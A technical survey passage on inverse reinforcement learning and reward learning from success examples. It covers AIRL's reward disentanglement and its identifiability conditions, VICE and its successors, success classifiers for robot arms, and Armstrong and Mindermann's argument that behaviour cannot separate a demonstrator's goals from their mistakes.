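When the match is perfect, $e^f$ equals the demonstrator's policy, so $f = \log \pi_E(a\mid s)$. This is the action's advantage, which is its value minus the value of the state it starts from, with the entropy bonus included in both. In the two-room flat, where the robot goes to or stays in the kitchen 71 per cent of the time, $f$ is −0.34 for actions that end in the kitchen and −1.24 for those that end in the hall.

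A robot trained on this $f$ in the same flat will behave like the demonstrator. But if the controls are reversed, so that "move" keeps the robot where it is and "stay" sends it to the other room, $f$ is still higher for "move" in the hall, and the robot remains there, choosing "move" forever. Fu and colleagues call such a reward entangled with the environment. A disentangled reward has the same optimal policies as the true reward under any transitions, and they prove that such a reward must depend on the state alone.

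AIRL therefore splits $f$ into two parts:

$$f(s,a,s') = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s).$$

The engineer keeps $g$ as the reward. The other terms, $\gamma h(s') - h(s)$, have the form of potential shaping, and $h$ accounts for the part of the demonstrator's preferences that depends on where actions lead in this environment. If the environment is deterministic, the advantage is $r(s) + \gamma V^*(s') - V^*(s)$, where $r$ is the true reward and $V^*$ is the value function with the entropy bonus. This matches $g + \gamma h(s') - h(s)$ when $g = r$ and $h = V^*$, up to constants.

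Comparing values of $f$ separates $g$ from $h$ in the flat. From the hall, the two values of $f$ differ by 0.9, and only the term $0.9\,h(s')$ can account for this, so $h$ is 1 higher in the kitchen. Going to the kitchen from the hall and staying in the kitchen have the same $f$, so $g - h$ must be the same in both rooms. Hence $g$ is also 1 higher in the kitchen, which is the true difference in reward. A robot with reversed controls that learns from $g$ will therefore learn to go to the kitchen.

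Fu and colleagues prove that $g$ recovers the true reward up to a constant if the true reward depends only on the state, training reaches the exact optimum, and the environment is deterministic and "decomposable". Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, or if a chain of such links connects them. An environment is decomposable if all its states are linked. Comparing the two expressions for $f$ shows that $h$ is off by the same amount at every successor of a given state. Because all states are linked, $h$ is off by the same constant everywhere, so $g$ is off by a constant too.

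A nurse who must alternate between day and night shifts, but can choose a ward each time, illustrates why the links matter. Her record can show which ward she prefers, but not whether she prefers days to nights, because she never chooses between them. An environment meets the condition if the agent can stay in any state and can eventually get from any state to any other.

### A moved wall and two disabled legs

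Fu and colleagues tested transfer by learning a reward in one environment and using it to train a new policy in another. In random environments with 16 states and 4 actions, AIRL with a state-only reward recovered the true reward, and the new policy did as well as one trained on the true reward. When they let the reward depend on actions too, the new policy was only slightly better than random.

The second test was a maze. In the demonstrations, the agent had to go round a wall on the left to reach the goal, but in the test the gap was on the right. Only AIRL with a state-only reward reached the goal consistently. GAIL's learned policy scored −29.9, and guided cost learning with an adversarial discriminator scored about −41. The action-dependent rewards favoured the old path, which the wall now blocked.

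For the third test, they taught the ant to run forwards, then shrank and disabled its two front legs. A policy trained on AIRL's reward made the ant turn to face forwards and crawl on its hind legs, a gait that the demonstrations did not contain. This policy scored 130.3, compared with −58.8 for the policy GAIL had learned before the change and 315.5 for a policy trained on the true reward.

The ant's change of gait is impressive, but its score of 130.3 is only 41 per cent of what training on the true reward achieved, so Fu and colleagues are too generous in describing the behaviour as optimal or near-optimal. The comparison with GAIL is also uneven, because AIRL's policy was fully trained on the damaged ant while GAIL's had no training on it. The test therefore shows the benefit of having a reward to train on, rather than a fault in how GAIL imitates. Using a linear function for $g$ in the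 maze and ant tests may also have helped AIRL, since a linear reward is less able than a deep network to fit accidental details of the training environment.

A state-only reward can reduce performance when no transfer is needed. On HalfCheetah, AIRL scored 1,840 with a reward on states and actions, slightly above the demonstrator's 1,811, but only 892 with a state-only reward. This may be partly because the task's true reward also penalises effort, which depends on the action.

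### Problems with the conditions

Besides the recovery theorem, Fu and colleagues state a broader theorem that applies to any IRL method and also holds when actions have random outcomes. According to this theorem, any state-only reward that makes the demonstrator's policy optimal in a decomposable environment is disentangled. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) objects that the role of the agent's actions in the decomposability condition is unclear, and that the condition is too weak on some readings.

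A broken version of the flat shows the difficulty. In it, both buttons send the robot to the kitchen half the time and to the hall the other half. The rooms are linked, because each leads to both. But the robot has no influence over where it goes, so its choices are random under every reward, and an observer can learn nothing about the rooms from them. Cao and colleagues show that the demonstrator's policy determines a state-only reward up to a constant if and only if constant functions are the only functions on states whose expected value at the next step is the same for every action, in every state. In the broken flat every function has this property, so the condition correctly fails.

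*Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also finds cases where decomposability holds but AIRL cannot recover the reward. For $n$ states and a discount factor close to 1, it proposes the condition that $P - I$ should have rank $n-1$, where $P$ is the transition matrix. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) builds on this condition. The condition is easy to check, but it seems too weak by itself, because the broken flat meets it. Every entry of $P$ for that flat is a half, so $P - I$ has rank 1, which is $n-1$ for two rooms.

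AIRL's recovery theorem escapes the objection because it assumes that taking a given action in a given state always leads to the same next state. Gleave and Toyer restate the theorem with this assumption explicit, but it excludes many real environments. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains why the theorem fails without it. The value of an action is an average over possible next states, while AIRL's formula uses $h$ only at the state that actually followed. For example, if a coin toss decides whether an action leads to the kitchen or the hall, the room doesn't help tell whether the demonstrator or the learner acted, so the best discriminator would have the same $f$ in both cases. $h$ must then be equal in the two rooms, but the theorem needs it to be higher in the kitchen.

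Fu and colleagues answer that $f$ is then a single-sample estimate of the advantage. The lecture note shows that even if this estimate were right on average, recovery would not follow automatically, and the remaining equation leads back to Cao and colleagues' condition. Still, AIRL recovered the reward in the 16-state test, where Fu and colleagues drew the transition matrices at random, so breaking the assumption does not always prevent recovery.

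Later methods kept different parts of AIRL. *f-IRL* (2020), which matches how often the demonstrator visits each state, adopts AIRL's decomposability condition and its definition of a disentangled reward. *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) keeps a reward that depends on both states and actions, and bases the shaping term on empowerment, roughly how much an agent's actions influence what happens next. Fu and colleagues' theorem implies that a reward that depends on actions cannot be safe under every change of environment, though it may be safe under the changes an engineer expects.

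### A mistake in a new environment

These conditions all concern the environment, but AIRL also assumes that the demonstrations come from a policy that is optimal when the entropy bonus is included. The function $g$ recovers the reward for which the demonstrator's behaviour is optimal in that sense. If a demonstrator makes the same mistake every time, their behaviour can be optimal for a reward other than their own, and AIRL will return that other reward.

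In a larger version of the flat, there is also a study, and the robot can go from any room to any other. The true reward is 1 per step in the kitchen or the study and 0 in the hall, but the demonstrator wrongly believes that the study is worth −1. They spend 64 per cent of steps in the kitchen, 26 per cent in the hall and 10 per cent in the study. AIRL recovers exactly the reward they believe in, with the study at −1 relative to the hall.

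In this flat the demonstrator's mistaken belief does little harm. The demonstrator spends 74 per cent of the time in the two good rooms, and somebody with the right belief and the same amount of randomness would spend 83 per cent. But if the kitchen is then locked, a planner that maximises the learned reward stays in the hall and gets a return of zero, when going to the study would have given it 9. An imitator in the original flat would have lost about as much as the demonstrator did, but a planner that uses the learned reward in a changed environment can lose far more. None of the transfer tests could have shown this, because Fu and colleagues trained every demonstrator on the true reward.

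### Watching the demonstrator in several environments

Demonstrations from one environment are often not enough to identify the reward, even when the demonstrator makes no mistakes. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives conditions under which a reward learned from demonstrations in one environment transfers to slightly different ones, and a reward learned from demonstrations in two sufficiently different environments transfers to any. In the nurse's case, watching her choose her own shifts at a second hospital would show whether she prefers days.

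Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) let the learner choose the environments in which it sees demonstrations in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The learner first requests demonstrations in each available environment in turn. Once it has a rough estimate of the reward, it picks the environment where a demonstration would most reduce its remaining uncertainty. In 100 random mazes, a version without the first phase did as well with 20 demonstrations as taking the mazes in turn did with 100. This version often chose mazes with no route to any goal. A demonstrator who wanders evenly around such a maze shows that all reachable squares are worth the same.

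They also trained several methods on 100 demonstrations from a set of 10 random environments and tested them on 1,000 new ones. The table gives the worst shortfall from the best policy, multiplied by 100, so lower is better. The environments in the first set all differed from each other to a similar degree, while some in the second set were much more alike than others.

| Method | Evenly varied set | Unevenly varied set |
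|---|---|---|
| Reward, learner chooses environments | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Reward, environments in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Reward, one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Behavioural cloning, one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| GAIL, one environment | 26.62 | 96.06 |

With demonstrations from only one environment, a cloned policy transferred better than a learned reward, contrary to the usual argument that rewards are more portable. The learned reward had a separate value for each state-action pair, without AIRL's state-only restriction, so a single environment left much of it undetermined. GAIL did worst on both sets.

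In these experiments the demonstrator was again optimal for the true reward, apart from entropy. But Villin and colleagues also prove a bound for a demonstrator who is slightly wrong. They assume that the behaviour in every available environment is optimal, with the entropy bonus, for one and the same reward close to the true one. After $n$ rounds with $m$ demonstrations each, and leaving out constants and slowly growing factors, the learned policy's shortfall in an environment $P$ is at most about

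$$\frac{d_\star d_U}{nm} + \varepsilon_{\text{mis}} + g_\perp(P)\,B_\theta^2.$$

The first term shrinks as demonstrations accumulate. In that term, $d_U$ counts the independent aspects of the reward that the available environments can reveal, and $d_\star$ is a related number that also reflects how noisy the demonstrations are. The middle term, $\varepsilon_{\text{mis}}$, is the demonstrator's worst shortfall across those environments, which more demonstrations cannot remove. The last term covers aspects of the reward that matter in $P$ but that none of the available environments reveals, and $B_\theta$ limits the size of the reward. This term is zero if $P$ is one of the available environments.

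The bound covers a person who is mistaken about the task, or who acts more or less randomly than the learner assumes, but only if the deviation is very small. The distance between the two rewards, counting only the aspects that the environments can reveal, must be at most $1/R$, where $R = \eta B_\phi H(H+1)$. Here $H$ is the number of steps in a demonstration, $\eta$ measures how consistently the demonstrator picks better actions, and $B_\phi$ limits the size of the features. With the values from the experiments, $H = 100$, $\eta = 20$ and $B_\phi = 1$, $R$ is 202,000, so the mistaken reward would have to lie within about 0.000005 of the true one, on a scale where the true reward has a size of at most 1. The method may well tolerate larger mistakes than the proof covers.

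Many mistakes also don't fit any single reward, even a wrong one. In their own town, the drivers who had never heard of the shortcut seem to dislike its type of road. In a town with a sign to the shortcut, they would take it and seem to like that type of road. No single reward explains both records, so the bound does not apply, however small the loss in either town.

The bound also doesn't cover demonstrators who always take the same action in a given state, including those who are optimal in the ordinary sense. Rawat and Rust explain that without an entropy term, each state generally has a single best action, so an optimal policy never varies. The theory relies on variation to infer how much worse the other actions are. Villin and colleagues suggest treating such a demonstrator as one with a very large $\eta$, but $R$ grows in proportion to $\eta$, so the bound allows smaller mistakes as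 the demonstrator becomes more consistent.

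## How VICE learns from examples of success

GAIL and AIRL both need recordings of somebody doing the task. People can often recognise a finished job even when they can't make such a recording, so *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (Fu, Singh and colleagues, 2018) introduced VICE, which needs only examples of states in which the task is complete. For a robot that has to push a mug onto a coaster, these could be photographs of mugs standing on coasters. VICE reuses AIRL's discriminator to learn from these examples how likely any given state is to count as success, and trains a policy to bring success about.

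### Rewards as probabilities

VICE replaces the reward with an event, which either happens at step $t$ ($e_t = 1$) or does not. The reward is the logarithm of the event's probability:

$$r(s_t,a_t) = \log p(e_t = 1 \mid s_t, a_t).$$

The reward is the log probability of the event, so it is 0 when the event is certain and −0.69 when the chance is even. Any bounded reward function can be written this way after subtracting its maximum. The robot never has to observe the event, which suits a vacuum cleaner that can only estimate whether the floor is clean.

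The user must also choose when the event should happen, a choice Fu and colleagues call a query. Under ALL, the event should happen at every step; under AT, at one particular step; and under ANY, at least once. For example, suppose two plans each last two steps. Plan A has a success probability of 0.1 at the first step and 0.5 at the second, and plan B has 0.3 at both.

| Query | Plan A | Plan B | Better plan |
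|---|---|---|---|
| ALL | log 0.05 = −3.00 | log 0.09 = −2.41 | B |
| AT the second step | log 0.5 = −0.69 | log 0.3 = −1.20 | A |
| ANY | log 0.55 = −0.60 | log 0.51 = −0.67 | A |

ALL rewards steadiness and suits tasks such as balancing on a unicycle or driving without ever hitting another car. ANY suits most tasks that have an end, because it doesn't matter when the robot finishes or whether it finishes more than once.

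A program can compute these values backwards from the last step. Write $p$ for the event's probability at the present step and $V$ for the log-probability of meeting the query from the next state onwards. The updates are

$$Q_{\text{ALL}} = \log p + \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{V}\big], \qquad Q_{\text{ANY}} = \log\Big(p + (1-p)\,\mathbb{E}\big[e^{V}\big]\Big),$$

where the average is over possible next states. Under ALL the probabilities multiply. Under ANY the event happens now, or it fails to happen now and happens later. At the first step of plan A, $p$ is 0.1 and $e^V$ is 0.5, which gives $\log(0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.5) = \log 0.55$ for ANY and $\log(0.1 \times 0.5) = \log 0.05$ for ALL. The AT update is the same as the ALL update, except that $\log p$ counts only at the requested step.

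When actions have random results, this kind of inference is too optimistic, as it was for the driver in the tunnel. Fu and colleagues therefore maximise the log-probability that a run meets the query, averaged over runs, plus an entropy bonus. This doesn't always maximise the chance of success. Suppose one way of throwing a block succeeds with probability 0.9 or 0.1, depending on a coin toss, and another always succeeds with probability 0.4. The first succeeds more often overall, but its average log-probability is −1.20, against −0.92 for the second, so training favours the second.

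### Inverse reinforcement learning as the ALL case

Suppose a demonstrator triggers the event at every step of a run. If actions have certain results, the probability of a trajectory $\tau$ given all those events is

$$P(\tau \mid e_1 = \dots = e_T = 1) \;\propto\; \prod_t p(e_t = 1 \mid s_t,a_t) = e^{\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)}.$$

The ALL query conditions on the event happening at every time step. This gives the maximum-entropy distribution over trajectories, so fitting the event probabilities to demonstrations under ALL is ordinary maximum-entropy inference. The event then means only "behaving as the demonstrator should", and the learner needs the whole demonstration because the event has to happen throughout.

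The AT query needs only states from the requested step, and the ANY query needs only states from the first moment the event happens. In the formal statement of VICE, Fu and colleagues still assume that whoever produced the examples was optimal under the chosen query. This assumption matters much less than in GAIL, however, because the learner isn't given what the person did on the way to the outcome. Someone who gets the mug onto the coaster only once in fifty tries can still provide a usable example by photographing that success.

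### The training loop and its fresh negatives

The algorithm alternates between a classifier and a policy.

1. The user supplies success examples. The original version needs an action with each state.
2. The program runs the current policy and records the states and actions.
3. It trains the discriminator to tell the examples from the policy's own data. The function $f$ in AIRL's discriminator now stands for the event's log-probability.
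4. It improves the policy by one step of TRPO for the chosen query, using the learned probabilities, and returns to step 2.

A simpler method would train a classifier once, on success examples and on states that a random policy visits, and then use its output as a fixed reward. Suppose a four-legged robot's goal is 3 metres away, and random movement keeps it near its starting point. The classifier then has no data about the robot lying on its back 5 metres away, so its score there is a guess. Reinforcement learning searches for high scores, so the policy will tend to find states where the guess is too high. Scores that are too low are harder to notice because the policy avoids those states. Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019) argue in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* that a fixed classifier is safe only if its negative examples cover the entire state space,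 which is infeasible for camera images.

In VICE, the states where the policy ends up become negative examples in the next round. If the robot learns to lie on its back because that scores well, the classifier is soon trained on many such states labelled as failures, and their score falls. The theory behind this step is approximate. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that their derivation assumes the policy visits all states equally often, while the real negatives come from the states it actually visits.

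### Five simulated tasks

To test the effect of the query, Fu and colleagues first wrote the event probabilities by hand, so that they fell with distance from a target. In Lobber, where a robot arm throws a block at a goal, the policy trained with ANY had a smaller closest distance (0.25 against 0.36), while the one trained with ALL had a slightly smaller average distance (0.59 against 0.61). This is the expected pattern, but the spread across five trials was about 0.2 for each closest distance. In HalfCheetah, where a two-legged runner must reach a position, the reported closest distances are 0.97 for ANY and 2.01 for ALL. The second figure can't be right as it stands, because the average distance for ALL is 1.33 and a minimum cannot exceed an average.

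In the next experiments, VICE learns the probabilities from success examples. In Maze, a point moves through a small maze, and the program receives images of it from above. In Ant, a four-legged robot crawls to a goal 3 metres away. In Pusher, a robot arm pushes a cylinder to a goal, and the program again receives images. The table gives the average final distance to the goal over five runs, so lower is better. The learner in the last column had no examples but received a true success signal, which was 1 inside the goal region and 0 elsewhere.

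| Task and number of examples | Query | Fixed classifier | VICE | True success signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, 1,000 | ALL | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| | ANY | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| Ant, 500 | ALL | 2.71 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| | ANY | 3.93 | 0.62 | 1.01 |
| Pusher, 10,000 | ALL | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| | ANY | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

With the fixed classifier, the ant either made hardly any progress or finished further from the goal than it began. VICE outperformed the true success signal on the two harder tasks. The true signal stays at zero until the robot reaches the goal, whereas VICE's learned probability can rise as the robot gets closer. The true signal was better in Maze, where the robot finds the goal easily. On Pusher, VICE did about as well as a hand-written reward that used the exact positions of the arm, the cylinder and the goal.

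VICE performed almost the same with ANY and ALL queries in these tests. Its advantage over the fixed classifier seems to come from the fresh negatives, which later methods mostly keep while dropping the queries.

### Eighty photographs and a few dozen questions

Ten thousand images and 1,000 rounds of training are too much for a physical robot, so Singh and colleagues changed VICE to learn from 80 images per task. They replaced TRPO with an algorithm that reuses old experience, and filled in the missing actions for the success images by sampling from the current policy.

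Singh and colleagues also have the program show the user one image at fixed intervals and ask whether it shows success. The program picks the image that the classifier has scored highest since the last question, because a policy can only exploit states that the classifier scores too high. If the user says yes, the program adds the image to the success examples. If the user says no, nothing changes, because the program already treats the state as a negative. They preferred these questions to asking people to compare behaviours, partly because every attempt may be equally bad early in training.

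Neural classifiers tend to jump from "failure" to "success", which gives a learner little guidance. Singh and colleagues smoothed theirs by training it on blends of two images, with the labels blended to match, so that an image made of 70 per cent success and 30 per cent failure has the label 0.7. In simulation, this improved performance a good deal at opening a door and picking up a ball, but slightly worsened it at pushing.

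They tested four methods on a real robot arm that saw only camera images. The success rates below come from 10 trials each.

| Task | Training time | Questions | VICE with questions | Questions only | VICE only | Fixed classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a mug onto a coaster | 90 minutes | 25 | 100% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Drape a cloth over a box | 4 hours | 50 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
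| Put a book in a shelf | 3 hours | 75 | 100% | 0% | 60% | 0% |

Ten trials per cell are too few for fine comparisons, but they are enough to show that the fixed classifier failed on all three tasks. The bookshelf task also shows an advantage of success examples over a single picture of the goal. The shelf had more than one free slot, the examples showed books in different slots, and the robot usually chose the nearest one.

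### When the learner's successes count as failures

VICE labels every state the policy visits as a negative, including those where the policy succeeds. In the version that asks the user questions, an image the user confirms as a success goes into the positive set but also stays in the negative set.

Suppose a task has a single success state, and an ordinary classifier is trained on equal numbers of success examples and states the learner visits. If the learner spends a share $q$ of its time in the success state, the best classifier gives that state a probability of $1/(1+q)$. This is 0.99 when $q$ is 0.01, 0.67 when $q$ is 0.5, and 0.5 when the learner is always there. The reward for success falls as the learner improves, but it remains higher than the reward for any other state, so in this simple case the policy stays in the success state.

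The problem is worse when the learner's successes look different from the user's. If the examples show books only in the left slot, the classifier treats a book in the right slot as a failure every time. Even when the robot puts the book in the left slot, a strong classifier may learn to tell the robot's photographs from the user's by the lighting, as in the camera experiments with GAIL.

One remedy is to treat the learner's states as unlabelled, meaning a mixture of successes and failures. *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, which *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning* (2019) introduced under that name, starts from the observation that policies exploit errors in learned rewards. *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* (2020) writes out the loss for a reward model $R$:

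$$\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{+}[-\log R] + \mathbb{E}_{U}[-\log(1-R)] - \eta\,\mathbb{E}_{+}[-\log(1-R)].$$

Here $+$ stands for the positive examples, $U$ for the unlabelled data, and $\eta$ for the designer's assumed share of successes in the unlabelled data. The last term removes the expected successes from the unlabelled data. In the one-state example with $q = 0.9$, setting $\eta$ to 0.9 gives success the correct score of 1. But the 2020 paper sets $\eta$ to 0.5 throughout, which gives a score of only 0.56, hardly better than the ordinary classifier's 0.53. The right value of $\eta$ also changes as the policy improves. And because the correction uses the positive examples themselves, it does not help with a book in a slot that no example shows.

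If a separate signal identifies which episodes succeed, the learner's own successful episodes can serve as positive examples. Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL*, train a discriminator to distinguish earlier successful episodes from failed ones. The reward for a state-action pair is the true outcome signal plus a weighted bonus, $\log(w^+/w^-)$, where $w^+$ and $w^-$ are the pair's frequencies in successful and failed episodes. A pair that is three times as common in successes earns a bonus of $\log 3 \approx 1.10$ before weighting. Tsao and colleagues cap the bonus and prove that, in deterministic environments, a policy that maximises the combined reward also maximises the outcome signal. In their tests, the bonus roughly doubled the speed of fine-tuning a vision-language-action model.

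This approach depends on the outcome signal. In many robot systems, that signal comes from an automatic detector, and when the detector marks a failed episode as a success, the episode becomes a positive example. *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (2026) studied such episodes in simulation. Data from the robot's own joints could reveal some of them, but only through speed differences of about one part in a thousand, which a real robot's sensors would miss.

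### Rewards for states nobody has visited

Early in training, a classifier can separate the success examples from the states the robot has visited so perfectly that all the visited states score near zero. Li, Gupta and colleagues (2021) found in *MURAL* that this happens in practice, and that common ways of smoothing the classifier can produce misleading rewards. In one comparison, VICE learned a misleading reward that favoured x–y closeness to the success examples, and the learner got stuck.

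Their method asks how easily the classifier could accept either label. For each state it trains the classifier twice, once with the state labelled a success and once with it labelled a failure, and compares how well each label fits. When every state has its own parameter, the result is

$$p(\text{success} \mid s) = \frac{G(s)+1}{N(s)+G(s)+2},$$

where $G(s)$ counts the state's appearances among the success examples and $N(s)$ counts the policy's visits. A state that appears in neither set gets a half. After 8 visits and no success example it gets a tenth, so the robot has a reason to go somewhere new. With a neural network, unvisited states that resemble success score higher than others, and the exploration has a direction. Training the classifier twice for every state would take too long, so MURAL first trains a network that can adapt to a new label in one step.

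Li and colleagues tested MURAL in simulation on two mazes, three arm tasks, a walking ant and a robot hand. It learned faster than VICE, and by the end it had visited only about 70 per cent of the states in one task, so it was not simply exploring everything. The formula doesn't solve the labelling problem, though, because a success state with 10 examples and 90 visits still gets only 11/102, or about 0.11. MURAL reduces the problem by training on equal numbers of examples and visited states.

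### What success examples leave open

A state may solve the task only some of the time, for example because the image doesn't show whether a lid is tight. Eysenbach, Levine and Salakhutdinov (2021), in *Replacing Rewards with Examples*, showed that success examples alone cannot determine how often it does. By Bayes' theorem,

$$p(e=1\mid s) = \frac{p_U(s \mid e=1)}{p_U(s)}\;p_U(e=1),$$

where $p_U$ describes the user's own behaviour. The examples give information about $p_U(s \mid e=1)$, but not about $p_U(s)$, which is how often the user was in that state at all.

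Suppose a person supplies 80 photographs of toys put away on a high shelf and 20 of toys put away on a low one. If the person tried the high shelf 160 times and the low shelf 20 times, the high shelf worked half the time and the low shelf every time. A learner that assumes equal numbers of attempts will conclude that the high shelf is four times as likely to work. VICE similarly assumes, without stating it, that the user visits each state as often as the learner does. This assumption fails when the two have different bodies, since a person may favour a shelf at eye level that the robot can hardly reach.

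Eysenbach and colleagues make the same assumption in their main method, but also offer a cautious alternative that maximises success under the worst possible $p_U(s)$. They prove that this amounts to making the states the learner visits resemble the success examples, as measured by the squared Hellinger distance. This trains the policy to reach many kinds of example, not just the easiest, so it still succeeds sometimes if a few examples are wrong.

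Their method also drops the separate reward. A classifier $C$ learns to predict whether an action will lead to success later, and $C/(1-C)$ is the discounted probability of that success. Success examples are labeled 1. A visited state's label depends on the classifier's prediction for the next state, so a state that leads to success no longer counts simply as a failure.

Eysenbach and colleagues tested this method with 200 success examples per task, and it outperformed VICE and the other methods on all seven simulated manipulation tasks. None of the others made any progress on hammering a nail or picking an object from a bin. VICE ran without the human queries that had made a large difference on the real robot. The new method failed when given complete demonstrations, presumably because it treated every state along the way as a finished task. Eysenbach and colleagues also report that its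 predicted probabilities are poorly calibrated even when its policies work.

### Success classifiers in 2025 and 2026

Some recent robot systems train simple classifiers on labelled data. *Dexterous Grasping with Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains binary classifiers on images from human teleoperation, using a script to label the images. *PAKT* (2026) trains a separate classifier for each of four assembly tasks, such as inserting a peg or a memory module, and gives a reward of 1 whenever the classifier's output exceeds 0.85. The threshold removes any incentive to push a score from 0.9 to 0.99, but a state that wrongly scores 0.9 still gets the full reward.

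*Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) defines the reward at each moment as the probability that the episode will end in success. The reward model learns this probability from success or failure labels at the end of each episode, without demonstrations, and adapts as the policy changes.

A third approach uses one large model to score many tasks from video and a written instruction. *Robometer* (2026) describes such a model and reports that, in cluttered scenes, a rival called RoboReward often gave its highest score when the robot handled the wrong object. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, found a similar fault in Robometer. When they used it as a fixed reward to fine-tune a policy for opening the middle drawer of a cabinet, success rose by 10.2 percentage points from 17.2 per cent, but failures in which the robot opened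 a different drawer rose by 10.9 points from 14.1 per cent. Training on the simulator's true completion signal raised success by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6 points, which was within the margin of error.

Robometer scored a success above a wrong-drawer failure only 54 per cent of the time, which is close to chance. The success rate looked satisfactory and did not reveal this weakness. Robometer also scored a random success above a random failure 85 per cent of the time, which hid the weakness because most failures make little progress and are easy to recognise.

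A small calculation shows why successes and wrong-drawer failures become more common together. Suppose the model scores a success at 0.8, a wrong-drawer failure at 0.7 and any other failure at 0.1, and that mild training multiplies the frequency of each outcome by $e^{\text{score}}$ before rescaling. Successes then rise from 17.2 to 26.8 per cent and wrong-drawer failures from 14.1 to 19.9 per cent. The model correctly ranks success above wrong-drawer failure, but both become more common because they score above the other failures, which they can replace.

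Luo and colleagues used this rule to predict, before training, which of three arrangements of blocks would cause trouble in a stacking task. Wrong-object stacks rose from 20 to 69 per cent in the arrangement they picked, but did not rise in the other two. The drawer result also held on a physical arm, where wrong-drawer failures made up 8.3 per cent of trials before training, 24.2 per cent after training on Robometer and 10.0 per cent after training on the true signal.

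They fix this by redrawing each video so that every object the instruction does not mention is back in its original place, then scoring that version. Opening the wrong drawer then earns no reward, and success rose by 14.1 points with almost no increase in wrong-drawer failures. Adding new negatives during training, as VICE does, would probably help too, since no success example would show the wrong drawer open, but a fixed reward model is never updated with them.

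### What the user still has to get right

False successes among the examples cause errors even when training works. If 8 of 80 photographs show a mug hanging over the coaster's edge, a policy that matches the examples exactly would leave the mug like that in one run out of ten. A policy that maximises a fixed classifier's score could leave it like that every time, if that is easier.

The examples also have to fit the query. An ANY query calls for examples from the first moment of success. If a user instead photographs mugs that have stood on the coaster for an hour, after the arm has moved away, the classifier could learn that success means the arm is absent. The query must in turn fit what the user wants. The vision-language-action model that put an object on a plate and then took it away would satisfy an ANY query, but not an AT query for the final step.

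Above all, the examples must contain everything the user cares about, including how the robot reaches the goal. If a glass was outside the frame, a photograph of a mug on a coaster looks the same whether or not the arm knocked the glass off the table on the way. A user could add an ALL query for "nothing is broken", but none of the VICE experiments combines queries like this. A demonstration, even by a clumsy person, would usually show the arm going round the glass.

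## What theory says about a demonstrator who is not optimal

A learner that watches a demonstrator who makes mistakes has to separate those mistakes from what the demonstrator wanted. GAIL, AIRL and their predecessors do this by assuming in advance how the demonstrator acts. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone cannot determine both a person's goals and their mistakes, so more data cannot remove the need for such an assumption.

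### Goals and skill in one record

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a pair $(p, R)$. $R$ is the person's reward function, and $p$ is a planner, a function that takes any reward function and returns a policy. The planner contains all of the person's skill, biases and mistakes. A pair is compatible with an observed policy $\pi$ if $p(R) = \pi$. They assume that the learner already knows $\pi$ perfectly and can predict every action, so the difficulty of inferring $R$ does not come from a lack of data.

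Every reward function is compatible with the policy. Whatever $R$ is, there is a planner that ignores it and always returns $\pi$. That planner is contrived, but a more natural one causes the same trouble. For any planner $p$, define its negative by $-p(R) = p(-R)$. Then

$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi,$$

so somebody who maximises $R$ and somebody who minimises $-R$ behave identically, like the two robots with opposite tastes in the two-room flat. Demonstrations from several environments, which help when the demonstrator is optimal, don't help here, because the two act alike in every environment.

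In Bayesian terms, the probability of the behaviour given a reward is $P(\pi \mid R) = \sum_p P(\pi \mid R, p)\,P(p)$, and computing it requires a prior $P(p)$ over planners. Maximum-entropy inference assigns all the prior probability to a single planner.

In much of machine learning, a preference for simple explanations gets round this kind of problem. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of the object. A program for $-p$ is a program for $p$ with one extra instruction that flips the sign of the reward, so the reversed pair is almost exactly as simple as the true one. Some absurd pairs are probably simpler. Any compatible pair must contain enough information to reproduce $\pi$, so the complexity of $\pi$ itself is roughly a lower limit, and these three pairs come close to it:

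| Planner | Reward | The person it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Returns $\pi$ whatever the reward | 0 everywhere | wants nothing and acts from habit |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the person does, 0 otherwise | wants exactly what they do at every moment |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the person does, 0 otherwise | hates everything they do |

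A sensible account, with lasting goals and a list of human biases, needs a longer program. This part of the argument is less rigorous than the rest, because program length depends on the programming language, and one could invent a language in which the sensible account has the shortest program. Armstrong and Mindermann restrict the claim to "reasonable" languages, a term nobody has defined precisely. The argument about the reversed pair is harder to rebut, since any ordinary language can flip a sign with little extra code.

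Choosing the wrong pair can greatly reduce the return. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem of Everitt and colleagues (2017) to a robot that acts for somebody whose reward function is unknown. Whatever policy the robot follows, there is a reward function for which its regret, the return it could have earned minus the return it did earn, is at least half the largest possible. For example, suppose there are two actions with rewards between −1 and 1. The largest possible regret is 2, from taking an action worth −1 when the other was worth 1. Tossing a coin, which ignores the observations, keeps the expected regret to at most 1, and no policy can guarantee less.

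### How much one has to assume about people

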